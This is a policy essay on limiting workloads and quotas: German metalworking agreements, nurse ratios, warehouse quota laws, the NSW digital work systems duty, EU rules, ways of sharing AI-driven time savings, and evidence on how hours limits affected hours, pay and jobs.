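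The agreement regulates stopwatch timing, which Congress had tried to ban. The employer has to name the people who collect timings, and workers must get at least 24 hours' notice, with the reason, before anyone times their job by hand. Whoever does the timing must write in permanent ink and record the conditions in enough detail for someone else to repeat the study. No one may film a worker without written consent. The employer can still measure work, but the works council, which represents the staff, can check the measurements.

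The agreement also guards against norms that are too tight. Across each plant, piece workers' total earnings may not fall below 130% of the agreement's basic piece-rate pay. If basic pay comes to 100,000 marks and the employer has cut the time allowed so far that workers earn only 120,000, it must pay another 10,000. The employer is exempt only if the works council agrees that the workers are to blame, and a conciliation board decides if the two sides can't agree. An employer therefore gains little by setting times that hardly anyone can beat.

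On assembly lines, employers may not normally split existing jobs into shorter ones. They also have to agree with the works council on how many people staff the line and how many stand by to relieve them. The conciliation board's decisions on these points, and on disputes over the time allowed for a job, are binding. A worker who complains about a time keeps earning her average pay until the dispute ends, whereas a cotton mill worker could lose her job for complaining. If she wins, the better rate applies from the day she complained, but a rate cut won by the employer applies only from the day of the decision.

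When the union and the employers amended the agreement in 1987, they changed its rules on hourly pay but kept the recovery minutes. The minutes stayed in the written agreement for thirteen years, which doesn't prove that every worker got a break every hour. Still, the employers never bargained the minutes away, though they had several chances to do so if they resented them.

### Patients per nurse

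Nurse staffing ratios are the best-studied workload limits, because hospitals record patient numbers, nurse numbers and deaths. A 1999 California law required the state health department to set a maximum number of patients per nurse for each type of ward. For general medical and surgical wards, the hospitals' association proposed ten patients and the largest nurses' union proposed three. The department set the limit at six from January 2004 and five from 2005. The limit in intensive care was two.

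Both sides kept fighting over the rule. In 2004 a court held that the ratios apply at all times, so a hospital must cover for nurses on their lunch breaks. Later that year the governor tried to postpone the step from six patients to five, and the union sued and won. The dispute was expensive, but everyone knew what it was about. A nurse with seven patients can tell, by counting them, that the hospital is breaking the law.

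The ratios did reduce workloads. The nursing researcher Linda Aiken and her colleagues surveyed more than 22,000 nurses in California, New Jersey and Pennsylvania in 2006. On medical and surgical wards, California nurses each had about two fewer patients than nurses in the other states. They calculated that with California's staffing, deaths among surgical patients would have been 11% lower in Pennsylvania and 14% lower in New Jersey. Those percentages come from comparing hospitals at one point in time, and hospitals with more nurses may also be better in other ways.

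In a more demanding test, Cook, Gaynor and colleagues (2012) compared California hospitals that had to hire many nurses to comply with hospitals that already met the ratio. Staffing improved in the hospitals that had been short of nurses, but their patients did no better than patients at the other hospitals on either outcome studied, bedsores or deaths after complications.

Queensland's results were more encouraging. From July 2016, the Australian state limited nurses on certain wards of 27 public hospitals to an average of four patients by day and seven at night. Matthew McHugh and colleagues compared these hospitals with 28 others in a 2021 *Lancet* study. After two years, a patient's odds of dying within thirty days of admission had fallen by 11% in the hospitals with ratios. The odds had risen by 7% in the other hospitals, though that increase could have been due to chance. The state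 chose which hospitals would have ratios, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, but the before-and-after comparison makes this stronger evidence than Aiken's.

The effect on patients remains uncertain, but a ratio does lower the number of patients each nurse has, and a hospital can't easily get round it by asking nurses to work faster. It can still give them other duties, such as work that assistants used to do, and it can fill the beds with sicker people. California tries to deal with this by requiring hospitals to add nurses when patients need more care, but hospitals use their own systems to assess that need, which makes the requirement much harder to enforce than the fixed ratio.

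A fixed number also goes out of date. If software took over the record keeping, five patients might become less work than four used to be, and hospitals would have a reasonable case for raising the limit. The limit has no equivalent of GM's rule for new tools, so hospitals would have to persuade the state to change the regulation. That protects nurses from a sudden increase but could leave patients waiting for beds that the hospital could safely staff.

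### Quotas that workers set for themselves

Workers without a contract or statute to rely on have often agreed among themselves to limit output. Stanley Mathewson, who took jobs as a laborer to see how people really worked, collected 223 cases at 105 workplaces for *Restriction of Output Among Unorganized Workers* (1931). Many of the workers he met held back because they expected managers to cut the piece rate or lay people off if they worked faster.

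The sociologist Donald Roy found the same thing while running a drill in a machine shop for most of a year in the mid-1940s, as he described in *Quota Restriction and Goldbricking in a Machine Shop* (1952). On jobs that paid well, the men stopped turning in work once they had earned about $1.25 an hour, and spent the rest of the shift idling or working slowly. Colleagues warned Roy that if he turned in more, the methods department would immediately re-time the job. On jobs that paid poorly, the men made little effort and took the guaranteed hourly wage.

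The men at the shop used their quota to defend themselves against the ratchet effect, and it had some strengths. It was a single figure that everyone knew, the men enforced it themselves, and managers couldn't easily tell how fast a job could go. But the shop lost output, the men spent hours every week pretending to work, and any worker with a better method had good reason to hide it.

Hidden AI use looks like the modern equivalent, and it seems to be common. In a 2025 survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries by KPMG and the University of Melbourne, 57% of employees admitted hiding their use of AI and presenting its work as their own. But people hide it for many reasons. Some fear looking lazy or incompetent, and others are breaking a company rule. Ivanti, a software company, reported in 2025 that about a third of workers who used generative AI kept it secret. Of those, 36% liked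 having an advantage over others and 30% feared losing their jobs.

Roy's machinists hid their speed to protect the whole group, but someone who hides AI use to get ahead of colleagues gains most when the rest of the group doesn't have the same advantage. Because people may hide AI use for either reason, these surveys can't show how many are doing it to keep a norm down. It would be better to ask AI users whether they have finished work early and delayed handing it in, and whether their colleagues know.

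Secret limits are also likely to get weaker. Roy's managers had to send someone to time a job, but an employer that pays for an AI tool can look up who uses it and how much. Workers can hide their use by paying for their own tools, though this puts the company's data at some risk. The Korean workers described earlier, who seem to have kept the time they saved with AI, may have been able to do so because their managers hadn't yet checked how much they used it.

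### A review load that can change

The cotton code's rule on machine loads set no numerical limit, and only the mill owners could decide what it meant. Nurses have a numerical limit and a union willing to go to court over it, but no quick way to change it. The GM and German agreements come closest to what an AI-related limit would need, because they also set out how to revise a norm when the work changes.

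The software reviewer from the previous section, for example, needs two hours for each change, so her limit is 20 changes in a forty-hour week. The employer and a reviewers' representative would time a sample of reviews together and split the job into steps. They might find that she spends 30 minutes checking style and tests, and 90 minutes working out whether the change does what it should. If a new AI tool takes over the first step completely, the time per change falls to 90 minutes and the limit rises to 26. If the employer then says the tool also makes her faster at the rest and asks for 40 changes a week, the employer has to show that the rest now takes an hour instead of 90 minutes.

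Planting known faults, as in the earlier check for overload, would help settle that argument. The limit should rise above 26 only if reviewers who spend an hour on the second step catch as many faults as before. New AI models arrive every few months, so the two sides should agree on dates for timing the work again, perhaps twice a year. Reviewers should keep any time they save between those dates, so that they don't hide faster methods as Roy's machinists did.

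The arrangement needs someone who can see the timings and object without losing pay. German works councils have these rights, and so do many unions, but most American offices have neither a works council nor a union. A law could give individual workers a right to a written statement of what their employer expects of them, as some recent laws on warehouse quotas do. The cotton workers' experience suggests that such a right won't achieve much unless someone other than the employer hears the complaint.

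## Limiting quotas set by software

Many warehouses now time workers through their scanners, whereas managers in Roy's machine shop had to send someone to do the timing. Each time a worker scans a package, the software logs who handled it and when, so it can calculate her speed, compare it with a target and alert a manager if she falls behind. Researchers call this algorithmic management, the use of software to assign, time, monitor or rate work.

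Software can derive such a target from what people did last month, without anyone studying the job. The choice of formula matters a lot. Suppose five clerks settle 18, 19, 20, 21 and 22 insurance claims a day. The fastest then gets an AI tool and settles 30, while the other four keep their old tools.

| Formula for everyone's target | Before the tool | After the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Median (the middle clerk) | 20 | 20 |
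| Average | 20 | 21.6 |
| Average of the top two | 21.5 | 25.5 |

If the employer bases the target on the top two clerks' output, the target rises by four claims a day for everybody because one person has better software. A target based on the average rises less at first but keeps climbing. If the four other clerks strain to reach 21.6, the next average is 23.3, and if they reach that, the one after is 24.6. The median stays at 20 until a third clerk exceeds it.

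Some employers rank workers instead of publishing a quota. If a warehouse with 1,000 workers warns the bottom 5%, fifty people will always get a warning, and if everyone speeds up by a tenth, it will be the same fifty. This is positional competition, and it also means that workers can't know at the start of a shift how much work will be enough to avoid a warning.

Veronica Kern, who sorts products at an Amazon warehouse in Moreno Valley, California, said her manager told her she was in the bottom 5% and had to speed up (Los Angeles Times, *Amazon fined nearly $6 million for violations at Inland Empire warehouses*, 2024). Managers showed workers live data on how far they were falling short, but often wouldn't tell them what the target was.

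### Warehouse quota laws

California was the first state to regulate these targets. In findings attached to an earlier bill in its 2019–20 session, the Legislature described tasks timed to the minute or second, suspension or dismissal for workers who fell short, and workers skipping restroom breaks to keep up. The law that eventually passed, Assembly Bill 701, took effect in January 2022. It covers employers with at least 100 workers at one warehouse or 1,000 across the state.

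California's warehouse quota law defines a quota as a required speed or amount of work in a defined period that workers may be penalized for missing. According to the California Department of Industrial Relations' *Frequently Asked questions on Warehouse Quotas (Assembly Bill 701)*, employers must give each worker a written description of every quota, including the possible penalties. They can't discipline anyone, including through a bad performance review, for missing a quota they didn't disclose. Workers who think a quota made them miss a break can also ask for their own speed data for the past 90 days. If the employer punishes someone within 90 days of their first such request in a year, the law presumes retaliation unless the employer can show otherwise.

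The other half of the law bans quotas that leave no time for meal and rest breaks, for the restroom (including the walk there) or for following safety rules. An Amazon worker told Connecticut lawmakers in 2023 that he had to pack 200 boxes an hour, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Fights States on Defining Quotas in Warehouse Safety Laws*. That is 18 seconds a box, or 1,600 in eight hours. If rest breaks and restroom trips take half an hour of the shift, the arithmetic is:

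highest lawful quota = speed while working × (shift − protected time)

A packer who can sustain 200 boxes an hour packs 1,500 in the remaining seven and a half hours, so a quota of 1,600 would be unlawful for her. A colleague who packs 214 an hour could meet that quota and still take every break. The rule doesn't specify whose speed counts. It works like a compulsory rest rule, and somewhat like the paid recovery minutes in German metalworking, though the German agreement also protects workers from being allotted too little time for their tasks. A California employer that respects the half hour can still raise the pace during the rest of the shift until it breaches a safety standard.

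State officials made some effort to enforce the law. Jefferson Public Radio's *California hits Amazon with fines under warehouse worker law* (2024) reports that the law covered more than 1,100 workplaces, that the Labor Commissioner's Office received 168 complaints in 2022, and that inspectors made nearly 100 visits in about two and a half years. The largest penalties came in May 2024, when the office cited Amazon over two warehouses. 404 Media's *California Fines Amazon $6 Million for 59,017 Separate Warehouse Violations* puts the total at $5,901,700, or $100 per violation. Nearly 3,000 people worked under the undisclosed quotas, according to KQED's *California Fines Amazon Nearly $6 Million for Breaking Warehouse Worker Safety Rules*, so the fine was about $2,000 per worker. Fines on other employers since September 2023 totaled about $1.9 million.

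Amazon appealed. It told the Los Angeles Times that it has no fixed quotas and that it judges workers over a long period, relative to the whole site's performance. The commissioner's office answered that the test is whether workers face discipline for working too slowly, whatever the employer calls its system. That seems right as policy, since a ranking backed by warnings puts at least as much pressure on people as a fixed number. But Amazon's argument has some support in the statute. In the definitions reproduced by Counsel Stack, the period for a quota can't be longer than a shift, so a weekly or monthly target may not be covered at all.

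Other states have copied California, with changes. New York's law dates from June 2023, Minnesota's from July 2023 and Oregon's from January 2025, according to Littler's *Warehouse Quota Notice Laws*. Washington's rules began in July 2024, Connecticut's governor signed a law in March 2026, and Rhode Island has since followed. The Washington State Department of Labor & Industries treats a "rate" or "production expectation" as a quota if it works like one, and also counts quotas set for a team. Its *Warehouse Quota Standards* also require employers to allow time for fetching tools and clocking in.

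New York also lets workers request the combined speed data of similar employees at the same site, along with their own, and gives employers 14 days to provide it (Insurance Journal, 2023). This matters more when the target is a ranking, because a worker can check whether she really is near the bottom and whether the whole group is speeding up. She can't sue if the employer refuses, though, because only the state can enforce the law. Minnesota's law requires the state to investigate any warehouse whose injury rate is at least 30% above the industry average, so it can reach an employer whose paperwork is in order but whose pace is still injuring people.

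Researchers don't seem to have tested whether any of this has slowed the work or prevented injuries. A union-backed analysis cited by KQED found that Amazon had 35% of American warehouse workers in 2023 and 53% of the serious injuries, which makes its serious injury rate about twice that of other warehouses. That is a reason for a law, but it doesn't show that one works. The size thresholds would allow a decent test. Researchers could compare how injuries changed in warehouses with 110 workers and in those with 90, before and after each state's law began, leaving out small sites that belong to large companies.

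For now, the best sign of how the laws work is who uses them. In October 2026 a coalition of unions and community groups asked New York's labor department to investigate Amazon, according to the Teamsters' *COALITION DEMANDS NEW YORK DEPARTMENT OF LABOR INVESTIGATE AMAZON SAFETY VIOLATIONS* (2026). Open Society Foundations' *How Union Members Organized to Hold Amazon Accountable* describes members of Amazon's union in New York winning a state investigation of their warehouse. These are organized workers with lawyers and press officers, and a packer acting alone with a printout of her last 90 days has much less chance of getting an inspector to come.

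### The duty in New South Wales

The Australian state of New South Wales instead treats software-driven workloads as a health and safety matter. Its parliament passed the Digital Work Systems Act on 12 February 2026. The Act defines a digital work system as "an algorithm, artificial intelligence, automation or online platform" and applies to offices as well as warehouses.

The wording is less strict than the publicity suggests. Under the NSW Parliament's *Work Health and Safety Amendment (Digital Work Systems) Bill 2026* (2026), a business must ensure, "so far as is reasonably practicable", that its use of these systems doesn't put workers' health and safety at risk. A new section 21A repeats the duty for work that a system allocates. The same section lists four risks that the business must consider:

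- "excessive or unreasonable workloads"
- "excessive or unreasonable metrics" for assessing and tracking performance
- excessive or unreasonable monitoring or surveillance
- unlawful discrimination

The duty requires the business to consider these risks but not to avoid them. An unreasonable workload that harms nobody's health breaks no rule if the business has considered it. The Act doesn't define "excessive". The text of the duty also contains no rule on pace and no requirement for human oversight. Yet according to OHS Reps' *NSW PASSES DIGITAL WORK SYSTEMS ACT 2026*, Mark Morey, then secretary of Unions NSW, said that there would now be "clear rules and real human oversight" when an algorithm decides someone's pace of work.

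Even so, a duty of this kind has an advantage over a quota law, because an inspector only needs to find a system whose use puts people's health at risk, not a number, a written target or a punishment. The law firm Holding Redlich expects the state's safety regulator, SafeWork NSW, to begin with education and notices ordering employers to assess the risks. The regulator has also promised about 20 specialist inspectors for psychological hazards, whose work will include digital systems.

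The most heated argument was over union access. Some union officials hold permits to enter workplaces and investigate suspected safety breaches. The Act lets them require "reasonable assistance" to access and inspect a digital work system relevant to the breach. They must give 48 hours' to 14 days' notice, and a company that refuses can be fined up to $66,770, as the law firm Mallesons explains in *New AI related changes to NSW Work Health and Safety laws*. An employer doesn't have to help if doing so would break another law.

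Business NSW's *HEAVY‑HANDED AI RULES SET TO SLUG NSW BUSINESS* (2026) warned that officials would gain access to scheduling software and company emails, and that the state was breaking with nationally consistent safety law. The lobby group wanted only government inspectors to have that access. Greenwood's *New Digital Work Systems Laws* (2026) gave the most concrete example of the concern. Builders often run everything through one portal, so an official checking how work is allocated might also learn the builder's margin on wages, or that an expensive concrete pour is due the next morning, which a union could use in a dispute.

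Parliament met some of these objections by dropping the word "software" from the definition, adding the notice period, and requiring a review after a year. Critics also did not mention that permit holders could already inspect any system relevant to a suspected breach, as SafeWork NSW's *Development of the Digital Work Systems Guidelines* points out. Only the right to the employer's help is new, and it matters because inspecting a scheduling algorithm takes a login and someone to explain it. Giving officials an export of workload data instead of a password to the whole portal could meet Greenwood's concern.

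Most of the Act isn't in force. In mid-2026 only the provisions on writing guidelines had begun, and SafeWork NSW was planning three rounds of consultation on the guidelines, ending with a public round of four to six weeks. The rest of the Act can't begin until at least a month after the guidelines are published. The state's opposition parties have promised to repeal the changes if they win the next election, due in March 2027, so the duty could disappear before anyone has enforced it. In October 2026 a review of Australia's model safety laws called for a national strategy on AI that covers work allocation and intensity, according to ACTU's *Unions back major safety overhaul to keep up with new workplace risks* (2026). Most states base their safety statutes on the model laws, so the idea could spread well beyond New South Wales.

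### European rules

The European Union has so far regulated algorithmic management mainly for platform work, such as food delivery and ride-hailing through an app. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write its 2024 platform work directive into national law. Platforms must tell workers which automated systems monitor them and make decisions about them, and must have people review the important decisions. For workers with an employment relationship, the directive also requires platforms to assess the systems' risks to physical and mental health, and forbids platforms to use the systems to put "undue pressure" on them.

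That ban is the closest thing in European law to a direct limit on software-driven pace. It has the same weakness as "excessive" in New South Wales, because courts will have to decide how much pressure is undue. The case is easy if a delivery app gives a courier 12 minutes for a ride that takes 14 at a legal speed, and harder if the courier can do it in 12 but is exhausted by the fortieth ride.

The directive doesn't protect an insurance clerk, because her employer isn't a platform. In December 2025 the European Parliament asked the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, to propose rules on algorithmic management for all workers. The Commission had already begun consulting unions and employers on a Quality Jobs Act, including on algorithmic management, and scheduled its proposal for the end of 2026. Even a quick negotiation between governments and the Parliament takes a year or more,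 and member states then usually get about two years to pass their own laws, so the act is unlikely to protect office workers before about 2030.

German workers have had a stronger right since 1972, when the law began requiring employers to get the works council's agreement before introducing or using technical devices that monitor workers' behavior or performance. Courts apply this to any device capable of such monitoring, even if the employer doesn't intend to use it that way, so ordinary office software can qualify. If the two sides can't agree, a conciliation board with a neutral chair decides. Since 2021, the law has also presumed that a works council needs an outside expert when it has to assess AI, and the employer pays for the expert.

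A works council can use its right to bargain over monitoring to influence targets indirectly. It may accept a new claims system on condition that managers see only team totals, or that nobody uses the logs in a performance review. But the right does not extend to limiting the work itself. In 2017 the Federal Labour Court struck down a scheme, imposed by a conciliation board, for an insurer to record continuously how much work its claims staff did. The court found that permanent monitoring intruded too much on the employees' privacy. Yet a council would need rather similar records to prove overload.

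A Hamburg labour court ruled in January 2024 that a works council couldn't stop employees from using ChatGPT through their own accounts. The employer couldn't see what they typed or how often they used it, so it wasn't monitoring anyone. If a manager expects faster work because everybody now has their own chatbot, the works council's right over monitoring technology doesn't protect the staff.

### Bills on robot bosses and clauses on AI

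Outside warehouses, California's legislators have focused on whether people or software make decisions about workers. In 2025 they passed Senate Bill 7, the No Robo Bosses Act, which would have barred employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that October, objecting that its notice requirements were too broad and would cover harmless tools. Its author, Senator Jerry McNerney, introduced a revised bill, Senate Bill 947, in 2026.

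Human review of dismissals is worth having because a manager might catch the software's mistakes, but it doesn't limit quotas. A manager could demand 30 claims a day, carefully review the file of a clerk who settled 24, and still dismiss her for missing the quota.

Unions have often tried to restrict employers' use of monitoring data to discipline workers. The Teamsters' current contract with the delivery company UPS prevents it from dismissing a driver solely on the basis of satellite tracking data, unless the driver was dishonest. UPS can still collect the data and plan tight routes. The restriction loosens the quota without requiring anyone to decide what it should be.

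AI clauses in journalists' contracts tend to require notice. Politico's contract requires 60 days' notice before the company introduces technology that will substantially change people's jobs, and human oversight of AI used in newsgathering. In late 2025 an arbitrator found that Politico had broken these terms when it published AI-written live summaries and gave subscribers an AI tool for generating reports. The ruling showed that an AI clause can be enforced. But these terms don't limit quotas, so a reporter whose editor raises the quota from three stories a day to four would have to rely on other parts of the contract.

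A union that wants to limit the target itself could start from the General Motors rule that managers may re-time only the step a new tool has changed. That rule still lets the employer take the whole saving, as when the insurance clerk's norm rose from 20 claims to 24. If the contract split the saving equally, her norm would be 22, and she would finish them in 440 minutes and go home 40 minutes early. The clause could be quite short:

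*When a tool reduces the time needed for a task, the employer may raise the output norm by no more than half of the increase the tool allows. Workers receive the rest as paid time off.*

The hard part is agreeing on how much the tool saves, which again calls for the joint timing described for the software reviewer. Employers will also point out that they paid for the tool, which is a fair argument for giving them a larger share of the saving, but not all of it.

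### What reaches an unwritten norm

These rules amount to four designs, and each depends on something that has to exist before it can help.

| Design | Examples | What must exist first |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | New York's speed data, Politico's 60 days' notice | a target or system that the employer admits to |
| Ban on harmful quotas | California's protected breaks, the EU's "undue pressure" | a quota or automated system, and a harm that the rule names |
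| General duty of care | New South Wales | a risk to health and a regulator who will act |
| Negotiated number | GM's production standards, a shared time saving | a union or works council |

Suppose a salaried analyst used to write one market report a week. Her manager has never set a target, but he has praised a colleague who writes three a week with AI, and he seems to favor quick workers when he assigns the interesting projects. She starts working in the evenings. Her situation is probably common. In the Unions NSW survey, 63% of respondents said their workplace had no formal policy on overtime, while 78% believed that refusing unpaid overtime would hurt their career or employment. The respondents were probably more aggrieved than most workers, but people can fear these consequences even without a written rule.

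A quota law wouldn't help the analyst, even if legislators extended California's version to offices. It wouldn't cover her because she earns a salary without overtime pay. Her norm is also weekly rather than per shift, and nobody has specified it. Most importantly, the law defines a quota as a target that workers can be punished for missing, whereas she is competing for a prize. Her manager can truthfully say that he disciplines nobody for writing one report. The software company's doubling goal would also fall outside the law, because it was a monthly target for the whole organisation.

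The California law's ban on punishing workers for missing a quota that the employer never disclosed is still worth borrowing. In an office, the rule could be that a manager may not count speed or volume against anyone in a review, pay decision or promotion unless the employer has written down how much it expects. The manager would then have to either state a norm, which the analyst could dispute, or judge the reports on their quality. He could still favor quick people, but he would need to give another reason, and a run of promotions that followed the output figures too closely would be good evidence against him.

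The New South Wales duty could cover her without amendment, if it ever takes effect. Section 21A may not apply because no system allocates her work, but the broader duty covers any risk from the business's use of AI, and the pressure on her comes from colleagues using it. She would have to show that her health was at risk, and a regulator with about 20 specialist inspectors would have to take up her case. A complaint from one analyst won't get far, but one from fifteen analysts who had kept diaries for a month might, especially with help from a union official who knew what to ask the employer for.

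Negotiation seems to be the only design that could give her an actual figure, and it can work even if no one has admitted to a norm. Her representatives could ask what the employer considers a normal week's work and keep pressing until they got an answer. If she has no representatives, the best substitute is probably the rule against undisclosed norms, backed by a health duty for the worst cases. Legislators drafting such a rule should define a norm by its consequences, as Washington does, and cover rankings and norms for any period of time. They could also require employers that base targets on other workers' output to use the median for people with the same tools, so that one enthusiast with a new AI model doesn't set the pace for everyone else.

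## Setting the level: what hours limits did to hours, pay, jobs and output

The effects of a limit on working hours depend largely on its level. Governments have changed the legal working week many times, often for only some workers, so economists have been able to compare those workers with the rest. The effects they have found are smaller than either supporters or opponents of these laws usually predicted.

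### Hours

The Fair Labor Standards Act of 1938 covered wholesale trade but not retail. *Hours of Work and the Fair Labor Standards Act* (Costa, 1998) compared hours in the two trades up to 1950 and found that when the standard week (the hours after which overtime pay begins) fell by 5%, the share of people working more than 40 hours fell by at least 18%. For example, a share of 50% would have fallen to about 41% or less.

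California had long required time and a half after eight hours in a day for most women, and in 1980 it extended the rule to men. Hamermesh and Trejo (2000), in *The Demand for Hours of Labor*, compared Californian men with men in other states and estimated that a 10% rise in the price of an overtime hour cuts overtime by at least 5%. Time and a half raises the price by 50%, so if the effect is proportional, a man who would have worked four hours of overtime a week would work no more than three.

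Goff (2021), in *Treatment Effects in Bunching Designs*, found a smaller effect using payroll records of the exact hours American workers were paid for each week. Many paychecks show exactly 40 hours, but 40 is also the customary week, so employers might have chosen it without the law. Goff separated law from custom by looking at weeks that included paid leave, which doesn't count towards the 40-hour overtime threshold. An employer avoiding the overtime premium can still schedule 40 hours of work in a week with a paid eight-hour day off, and the paycheck then shows 48. Goff attributed only about a quarter of the 40-hour paychecks to the law. By his preferred estimate, people who work at least 40 hours in a week work about half an hour less than they would without the law.

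Trejo (2003), in *Does the Statutory Overtime Premium Discourage Long Workweeks?*, found that the premium had no discernible effect on long workweeks. He followed 11 broad industry groups for 20 years, while Congress and the Supreme Court brought many more workers under the overtime rules. Data that coarse could easily miss an effect of half an hour a week. Employers may also have offset the premium by holding down basic wages, which would have left them little reason to shorten workweeks.

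South Korea's 52-hour limit reduced very long weeks but hardly changed average hours, although a hard cap ought to do more than an overtime premium. The limit reached firms with at least 300 employees in July 2018. *The Limitations of Overtime Limits to Reduce Long Working Hours* (Carcillo, Hijzen and Thewissen, 2023) compared them with firms of 100 to 299 employees, which did not have to comply until 2020. The share of employees working more than 52 hours fell by 1.3 percentage points, or a tenth. The share working between 41 and 52 hours rose by 4.7 points, mostly because fewer people worked exactly 40. The large firms seem to have shifted some overtime to employees who previously worked none, which is a fair result if the aim was to reduce exhaustion but a poor one if it was to shorten everyone's week.

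Lee (2022), in *Effects of a national work hours restriction in a high hours country*, gives a good reason to think this comparison understates the effect. Smaller firms also began cutting hours soon after July 2018, without waiting for their own deadline. Lee therefore compared groups of male full-time workers in different industries and occupations, some of which had hardly anyone above 52 hours and some of which had a large majority. The week shortened by 51 minutes more in a group with a fifth of its men above the limit than in a group with none. A simple formula shows how much a fully effective cap would have removed:

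average hours removed per worker = share of workers above the cap × their average excess

Before the law, Korean men who worked more than the limit averaged 60.35 hours a week, 8.35 hours over it. A fifth of the group was above the limit, so full compliance would have shortened the group's average week by about 100 minutes. The law shortened it by roughly half that much in its first year and a half, while the government was still holding off on prosecutions.

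Japan's cap allows 360 hours of overtime a year in ordinary conditions, or a week of about 47 hours. *Can Capping Overtime Improve Worker Welfare?* (Kawaguchi and Ogawa, 2026) followed 45,000 workers from 2015 to 2023. The average week fell from 54 hours to 46 among those who had averaged at least 47 hours before the law, and from 39 to 38 among the rest. Some of that drop would probably have happened anyway, because the people chosen for their long hours in 2015 to 2018 included some who were going through a busy spell, and the pandemic arrived within a year of the cap. But the workers with the longest weeks also became less likely to say they had more work than they could handle, and the share who were often or always extremely fatigued fell by about four percentage points.

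*The Impact of Overtime Limits on Firms and Workers* (Burdin, Kambayashi and Kato, 2026) finds in payroll data that affected Japanese workplaces cut overtime by 5 hours a month per worker. That was a quarter of the overtime but only about 2% of total hours, because most employees had never worked the extreme weeks the law targeted.

Older laws had modest effects too. Claudia Goldin found in 1988 that American state laws limiting women's hours in the early twentieth century shortened the working week only slightly, and by as much for men, whom most of the laws did not cover. Clark Nardinelli argued in 1980 that Britain's 1833 Factory Act mainly hastened a decline in children's mill work that better machinery and rising family incomes were already causing.

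### Pay

An employer can pay for an overtime premium by lowering the basic rate. Suppose a worker earns $20 an hour for a 50-hour week, or $1,000, and the law then requires time and a half after 40 hours. Her ten overtime hours now count as fifteen, so the basic rate that leaves her weekly pay unchanged is:

basic rate = weekly pay ÷ (total hours + ½ × overtime hours) = $1,000 ÷ 55 = $18.18

She gets $727 for the first 40 hours and $273 for the last ten. She still works 50 hours for $1,000, and the employer has obeyed the law. Few employers could cut an existing worker's rate this openly, but they can offer the next recruit $18.18 an hour or skip a couple of pay rises.

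Trejo (1991), in *The Effects of Overtime Pay Regulation on Worker Compensation*, found that American wages adjust in this direction, but not enough to cancel the premium. Goff also found a partial adjustment, and convincingly explains why the premium still affects hours. Employers set a worker's hourly rate when they hire her and rarely change it, but they change her schedule from week to week. Even if her basic rate were $18.18, sending her home after 45 hours instead of 50 in a quiet week would save $136, compared with $100 at the old flat rate. The premium can therefore shorten some long weeks even when it adds nothing to pay over the year.

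Employers can't offset an overtime premium by cutting base pay below the minimum wage. The 1938 act introduced a minimum wage along with the premium, and it was far more binding in the South, where wages were lower. Costa reported in the published version of her study in 2000 that the share of southern men working more than 40 hours fell by 23%, and the share of southern women by 43%. An overtime premium therefore has the most effect on workers paid at or near the minimum wage. If a similar law made employers pay extra for output above a norm, they could offer lower salaries to new analysts and programmers, who earn far more than the minimum, and still ask for the same output.

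Under a hard cap, workers lose pay for the overtime they can no longer work. Burdin and colleagues estimate that total monthly earnings fell by 1.4% in the affected Japanese workplaces, where higher basic pay and bonuses offset part of the lost overtime pay. Kawaguchi and Ogawa found that even people who used to work far beyond the cap lost almost no annual pay, so their hourly pay rose. The typical loss seems to have been small, though it would still matter to a family that relies on overtime pay.

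In Korea, monthly pay rose. Lee estimates that it grew by 1.7 percentage points more in a group with a fifth of its men above the limit than in a group with none. The cap probably wasn't the only cause. The government subsidized employers who kept salaries up after cutting hours, and raised the minimum wage by 16.4% in January 2018 and 10.9% a year later. Men who worked more than 52 hours earned much less per hour than other full-time men, so the higher minimum may well have helped them most.

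### Jobs

Campaigners have often promised that shorter hours would create jobs. A firm with 100 people on a 44-hour week uses 4,400 hours of work a week, and would need 110 people to get the same hours from a 40-hour week. Portugal gave job creation as its reason for restricting overtime in 1983. Batut, Garnero and Tondini (2022), in *The Employment Effects of Working Time Reductions*, tested this claim in five European countries that cut their standard week between 1995 and 2007.

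| Country | Took effect | Old and new standard week | Employees affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portugal | 1997–98 | 44 to 40 hours | more than 60% |
| Italy | 1998 | 48 to 40 hours | 18% |
| France | 2000 | 39 to 35 hours | 80% |
| Belgium | 2002 | 40 to 38 hours | 33% |
| Slovenia | 2003 | 42 to 40 hours | 21% |

Within each country, the study compared industries with the most affected workers to those with the fewest. Hours per worker fell by 1.3% more in the most affected industries. If employers had shared out the work, employment there would have risen by about 1.3%. Instead it seems to have fallen by about 2%, though a fall of that size could be due to chance. Total hours worked dropped by nearly 4%. The comparison can't pick up effects that spread across a whole economy, such as extra spending in restaurants by people with newly free evenings.

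France had already tried a smaller cut. In February 1982 it reduced the standard week from 40 hours to 39 and required employers to maintain the monthly pay of minimum-wage workers, just after the minimum wage had risen by 5%. In *Employed 40 hours or not employed 39* (2002), Crépon and Kramarz compared people who had been working 40 hours or more with people already working 36 to 39. Those with the longer weeks were more likely to lose their jobs over the following year, with estimated losses of 2% to 4%. An hour is 2.5% of a 40-hour week, so on these figures the cut destroyed jobs in about the same proportion as it reduced hours. But the study follows only people who already had jobs, so it doesn't count anyone the same firms hired.

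Firms that adopted France's 35-hour week early added staff, but the government had also reduced their social security contributions, and the economists who measured the gain attributed it to the cheaper labor. *Firm-Level Effects of Reductions in Working Hours* (Asai, Lopes and Tondini, 2023) reviews other comparisons that avoid this problem better. Alsace-Moselle, where the cut in hours was smaller for historical reasons, had much the same employment record as the rest of France. Large and small firms moved to 35 hours at different times, but their employment followed the same path. In Germany, Jennifer Hunt found that employment fell in industries that had negotiated shorter hours in the late 1980s and early 1990s, compared with industries that had not.

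The best evidence that work-sharing raises employment comes from Portugal. Raposo and van Ours, in *How a reduction of standard working hours affects employment dynamics* (2010), found that the move to 40 hours raised employment because fewer people lost their jobs. Asai and colleagues studied the same law at the level of individual firms and found that employment fell at those that had to shorten their hours. In a later version (2024), they trace the fall to reduced hiring. Both accounts may be partly right, since firms can keep their existing workers on shorter hours while hiring fewer new ones. If so, the law helped people who already had jobs but made it harder for the unemployed, whom work-sharing is supposed to help, to find work.

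Hours limits seldom created jobs, partly because governments usually protected monthly pay. Cutting the week from 44 hours to 40 on the same salary makes each hour 10% more expensive, so employers buy less labour. Protected pay isn't the only reason, though. When Quebec reduced its standard week from 44 hours to 40, monthly pay fell along with hours, and employment still did not rise.

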